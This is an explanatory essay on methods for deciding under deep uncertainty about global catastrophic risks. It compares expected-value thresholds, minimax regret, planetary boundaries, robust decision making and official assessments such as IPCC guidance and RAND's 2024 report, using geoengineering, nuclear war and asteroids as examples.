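A dispute about *p* matters to this decision only if the disputed range includes 1 per cent. Neither Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for climate change nor Ord's of 1 in 1,000 would justify the purchase. Futerman's range runs from below 0.01 to 2 percentage points, so narrowing it could change the decision. A larger potential loss would lower the threshold. If the loss were 10,000, the safeguard would be worth buying at any probability above 1 in 10,000, so Ord's estimate would justify the purchase but Halstead's would not.

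Rowe and Beard think a high upper estimate is a reason to pay more attention to a risk, and that policymakers are mistaken if they conclude from a very wide range that too little is known to justify acting. They cite an estimate, made with 90 per cent confidence, that the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001 and 7 per cent. Someone who gives the 7 per cent figure only a 1 in 5 chance of being right, and otherwise treats the risk as zero, still gets an annual chance of 1.4 per cent, which is enough to justify the safeguard.

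Another rule, which doesn't use *p*, is to keep the largest possible regret as small as possible. Regret is the difference between how a choice turned out and how the best choice in hindsight would have turned out. Someone who buys the safeguard and didn't need it has a regret of 1, while someone who doesn't buy it and suffers the loss has a regret of 99. A person following this rule will therefore buy the safeguard, whether the chance of disaster is one in two or one in a billion.

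Minimising the largest possible regret is convenient when nobody can agree on the probability, but it gives odd results when there are many possible disasters. Suppose at most one of them can happen, it would cause a loss of 100, and each needs its own safeguard at a cost of 1. If the list has 50 disasters, buying every safeguard has a largest regret of 50, which occurs if no disaster happens. Buying none has a largest regret of 99, and buying only some is worse than buying none. Minimising the largest regret therefore means buying every safeguard if the list has fewer than 99 entries and none if it has more. Someone could reverse the result by splitting one disaster into several versions, without anything in the world changing.

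### A safeguard with its own catastrophic risk

Solar geoengineering could reflect sunlight by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, as volcanoes do, or by brightening clouds. According to *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, there is considerable evidence that it would reduce the effects of moderate warming, but researchers have hardly studied whether it could prevent tipping points. It could cause conflict between major powers, and stopping it suddenly would cause rapid warming.

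Suppose the programme costs 1 and would prevent a climate catastrophe with a loss of 100, but could cause a catastrophe of the same size.

| What turns out to be true | Loss with the programme | Loss without it | Regret from going ahead | Regret from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither danger is real | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the climate danger is real | 1 | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Only the programme's danger is real | 101 | 0 | 101 | 0 |
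| Both are real | 101 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

The largest regret is now 101 for going ahead and 99 for holding back, so the rule narrowly favours holding back. If the loss from a catastrophe caused by the programme were 95 instead of 100, the largest regret from going ahead would be 96 and the rule would favour going ahead. Nobody can estimate such losses to within 5 per cent, so in practice the rule cannot be used to choose between them.

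We can still calculate expected value, but the calculation requires two disputed numbers, which are how much the programme lowers the chance of a climate catastrophe and how much it raises the chance of another catastrophe. The programme is worth its cost if the first number exceeds the second by at least one percentage point. The second is especially hard to estimate because a government would probably keep the programme going unless something terrible stopped it. Baum calls such a disaster, combined with the rapid warming that would follow, a double catastrophe. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a war or pandemic would stop the programme, and a 20 per cent chance that the rapid warming would then turn a survivable disaster into a collapse, the programme would add 2 percentage points to the risk of collapse.

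The 20 per cent would also depend on which disaster came first. Soot from a nuclear war would probably offset some of the warming, but a pandemic would produce no soot. A government would therefore have to weight the two cases by their probabilities.

Futerman would go further and compare every way geoengineering raises or lowers the overall risk, but doubts that good methods for this exist yet. Even the effect of research is unclear, because it might make deployment more likely or lead governments to agree on rules first.

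### Planetary boundaries as a precaution

The planetary boundaries framework is the best-known attempt to apply precaution on a global scale. Futerman compares the idea to standing at the edge of a dark forest, where it is better to stay out because nobody knows whether it is safe to go in. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries* lists nine processes through which people affect the Earth system and reports that humanity has crossed the boundaries for seven of them. For those seven, it is too late to stay out. The framework also doesn't show which boundary to retreat behind first if governments can't afford to deal with all seven at once.

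Critics object that planetary boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, and that no clear mechanism leads from crossing one to extinction or collapse. Futerman accepts both points but replies that any line would be arbitrary, and that the purpose is to avoid the unknown rather than a known catastrophe. This only partly answers the critics, because a limit can be arbitrary in its exact value and still need evidence for its rough level. Choosing a speed limit of 50 over 48 is arbitrary, but crash data show why it shouldn't be 200. Equivalent evidence for planetary boundaries would connect crossing them with harm to people, which is the connection critics say is missing. The Stockholm Resilience Centre itself says that the effects of crossing a boundary won't necessarily be immediate or drastic.

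Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, tried to fill this gap. Their framework sets one boundary beyond which nature suffers a catastrophe and another beyond which humanity does, and they apply it to phosphorus, which farmers need as fertiliser. They treat whether crossing the first boundary leads to crossing the second as an open research question, and do not estimate the probability that it does. They say the answer could determine how important it is to stay within planetary boundaries. Few people seem to have taken up the work, since, according to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, the two literatures still tend not to engage with each other.

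Economists would describe a fixed boundary as the starting point for a cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to stay within a given limit. A cost-benefit analysis would choose the limit by comparing the damage avoided with the cost of avoiding it. *A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries* tries to combine the two approaches. A fixed limit is easier to use when nobody can estimate the damage, but whoever sets it still makes a judgement about how much safety is worth.

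Precautionary limits can also be very strict. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, proposes a boundary of 100 metres in diameter for asteroids that might do global environmental damage, and 1 metre for those that might set off a nuclear war by accident. One-metre asteroids enter the atmosphere many times a year. The danger is that someone mistakes the explosion for an attack, and governments can reduce that danger by improving their warning systems, without deflecting any asteroids.

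### Policies that hold up across many models

Analysts who use robust decision making look for a policy that does acceptably well under many sets of assumptions, rather than the best policy under the most likely ones. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND set out the methods in a 2003 book. Analysts test several policies on a large number of models, find the conditions in which each one fails, change the policies to address those failures, and test them again.

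The losses in this table are invented. Suppose people have decided that any loss up to 30 is acceptable.

| Policy | Mild warming, programme continues | Severe warming, programme continues | Mild warming, programme stops suddenly | Severe warming, programme stops suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | 5 | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| Full programme | 10 | 15 | 60 | 90 |
| Small programme with faster emissions cuts | 15 | 25 | 25 | 45 |

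The small programme is the best policy in only one of the four cases, but it is acceptable in three, while the other policies are acceptable in two. An analyst would then try to make it acceptable in the fourth case, perhaps by adding spare aircraft in several countries to make a sudden stop less likely.

The drawback of this method is that the small programme's expected loss is 7.5 higher than the full programme's if mild and severe warming are equally likely and the programme is sure to continue. The full programme has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of a sudden stop is below about 16 per cent. So probabilities still matter, but people only have to agree on whether that chance is above or below about 16 per cent.

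Counting the cases also gives each the same weight, which is an implicit judgement about probability. If an analyst added ten more cases of mild warming with no interruption, all three policies would look better, and the differences between them would seem to matter less. Defining an acceptable loss is also a judgement. Robust decision making makes these choices explicit so that other people can dispute them, which is probably its main advantage over a single forecast.

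Analysts also cannot test every combination of assumptions. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with ten uncertain factors, each of which can be low, central or high, producing 59,049 combinations. Extreme values also become harder to avoid as factors are added. With 15 independent factors that follow bell curves, there is about an even chance that at least one will fall outside its 95 per cent range. Models can also omit important factors. Energy system models at the turn of the century largely left out solar panels, which are now central to planning. Elder and colleagues therefore want modellers to use smaller models, look for explanations that remain valid under many assumptions, and say plainly which uncertainties they have not explored. This advice fits well with Ord's preference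 for simple models, although he prefers them for their clarity and Elder and colleagues do so partly because simple models leave time to test more cases.

### When official assessments give a number

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has rules for reporting uncertainty that separate confidence from likelihood (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*). Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, expressed in phrases such as "very unlikely", which means 0 to 10 per cent.

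The rules let authors be more precise as the evidence improves. If they know only the direction or order of magnitude of an effect, they should give a confidence level where they can, but no probability. If they can give a range, they may attach a probability to it. They need high or very high confidence to give the probability of an event. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

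By these standards, hardly any existential risk figures would qualify, since researchers disagree even about the order of magnitude. But Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe effects, in words if necessary, and to rate their confidence in causes and effects separately. Separate ratings suit cascades well. An author could have high confidence that losing several major harvests at once would cause famine, but low confidence about whether those losses will happen.

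*Confident, likely, or both* reports criticism that authors applied the IPCC's uncertainty language framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report. It also finds that a marked rise in the use of confidence terms continued in three later special reports.

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study requested by the US Congress, gives no probability for either. It identifies seven kinds of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, such as accidents, escalation and a strike based on false information, and warns that they can overlap. There is little direct evidence about how likely these scenarios are, and the people involved adapt to one another. The report's committee thought it unclear whether an overall risk figure would be useful for policy.

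The National Academies were more positive about smaller questions, such as how reliably a detector at a border crossing would notice a given level of radiation, or which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit most often. They also concluded that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones, and easier to explain. Relative risks can help someone choose between two detectors, but they don't show whether either is worth buying, which is why the safeguard in the earlier example needed a threshold of 1 per cent and not just a ranking.

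A 2022 U.S. law requires a report every ten years with expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, including its likelihood (U.S. Code, 2022). It requires separate estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", which is rather odd, because a total is harder to estimate than its easiest parts.

RAND carried out the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which covered six threats. Its summary gives no combined figure, and the information it provides varies greatly from threat to threat.

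| Threat | What the summary says about likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | One impact about every 10 million years |
| Supervolcanic eruption | One about every 15,000 years |
| Climate change | Less than 1 per cent chance of warming above 4°C |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80 per cent |
| Pandemic | No figure |
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" |

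Over 30 years, the first two rates give a chance of about 3 in a million for the asteroid and 1 in 500 for the eruption. These are the chances of the events, not of human extinction. Willis and colleagues have medium confidence in what is known about how people recover from catastrophes, but low confidence in what is known about how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilisation or whether people would recover from such a collapse.

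The report gives two reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. The evidence on several of the threats is too sparse, and asking experts would not make up for that. The threats also arise from such different processes that comparing them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". The report instead favors describing how each disaster could unfold, which parts of the causal chain people understand, and where someone could intervene. Governments can then test and revise their plans against these storylines, much as in robust decision making. Lempert co-wrote the report.

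This is a sensible way to improve the plan for each threat, but it helps less with dividing a budget among them. A department that spends ten times as much on pandemics as on asteroids has made a judgement about their relative importance, whether or not it writes down a number. Leaving out the probabilities makes that judgement harder for outsiders to check.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests giving officials two numbers instead of one. Imagine a die on which one face has a star, two are blank and three are hidden. Lohn calls the share of faces known to have a star, one in six, Belief. The share that could have a star, including the hidden faces, is four in six, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between them shows how much is unknown. A single probability of 25 per cent could come from someone who knows a lot about a risk, or from someone who is 99.6 per cent ignorant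 and has three times as much evidence against it as for it.

Policymakers would benefit from knowing which it was. But the ignorant person's Belief is 0.1 per cent and their Plausibility is 99.7 per cent. The decision is hard because the 1 per cent threshold lies between these two numbers, and a policymaker still needs some other rule to decide.

### Keeping several methods in use

When a whole field is this uncertain, there is a case for using more than one method. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie distinguishes "cold" searches, which carefully explore ideas close to accepted ones, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. Currie argues that scientific institutions reward cold searches, but the study of existential risk needs hot ones because the events it studies are unprecedented and complex.

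A field can explore widely even if all its members are cautious, as long as they start from different assumptions. Sharing results too freely can narrow the search, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman found with simple models of scientific communities.

Suppose one method works half the time and another works 60 per cent of the time. A researcher who tries each once has a 20 per cent chance of seeing the worse one succeed and the better one fail, and may then abandon the better one. If ten researchers all follow the first one's result, there is a 20 per cent chance that the whole field abandons the better method. If each tests the methods separately, the chance that all ten abandon the better one is about 1 in 10 million.

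Futerman's *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* describes Anders Sandberg's suggestion for dividing the work. Sandberg pictures risks as a network with a densely connected core, where complex methods are needed. Further out, connections are fewer, and researchers can study how a few hazards combine. At the edge, they can study each hazard almost by itself. Asteroids probably belong near the edge, since nothing people do makes an impact more likely. Failures of food, trade and financial systems belong in the core.

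This is more useful than asking which approach is right in general, but people still have to decide where each risk belongs. Futerman thinks where most of the risk lies is probably a matter of basic assumptions, but evidence settles part of the question. The chance of a large asteroid impact over 30 years is 3 in a million, so little of the risk comes from large asteroids. Engineered pandemics are harder to place, because one person could start one, but trade, travel and governments' responses would affect how far it spread.

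Using several methods costs money. Futerman wants funders to support work that they think is a dead end, and to give up some of their power over what the field studies. Suppose a funder thinks an approach has a 90 per cent chance of being worthless. By expected value, funding it is worthwhile only if, in the other 10 per cent of cases, it would achieve at least ten times as much per pound as the funder's usual grants. That is possible in a neglected area, where researchers with the first few grants may find things that nobody has looked for.

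Ord says he is happy to wait for people who favour complex models to produce important results, but they need funding in the meantime. A funder who supports only the critics it finds convincing will mostly get work close to its own views, which is why Futerman wants other people to make some of the funding decisions. However, nobody can fund every line of research that might lead nowhere, and Futerman admits to not knowing how this fits with effective altruism's commitment to setting priorities.
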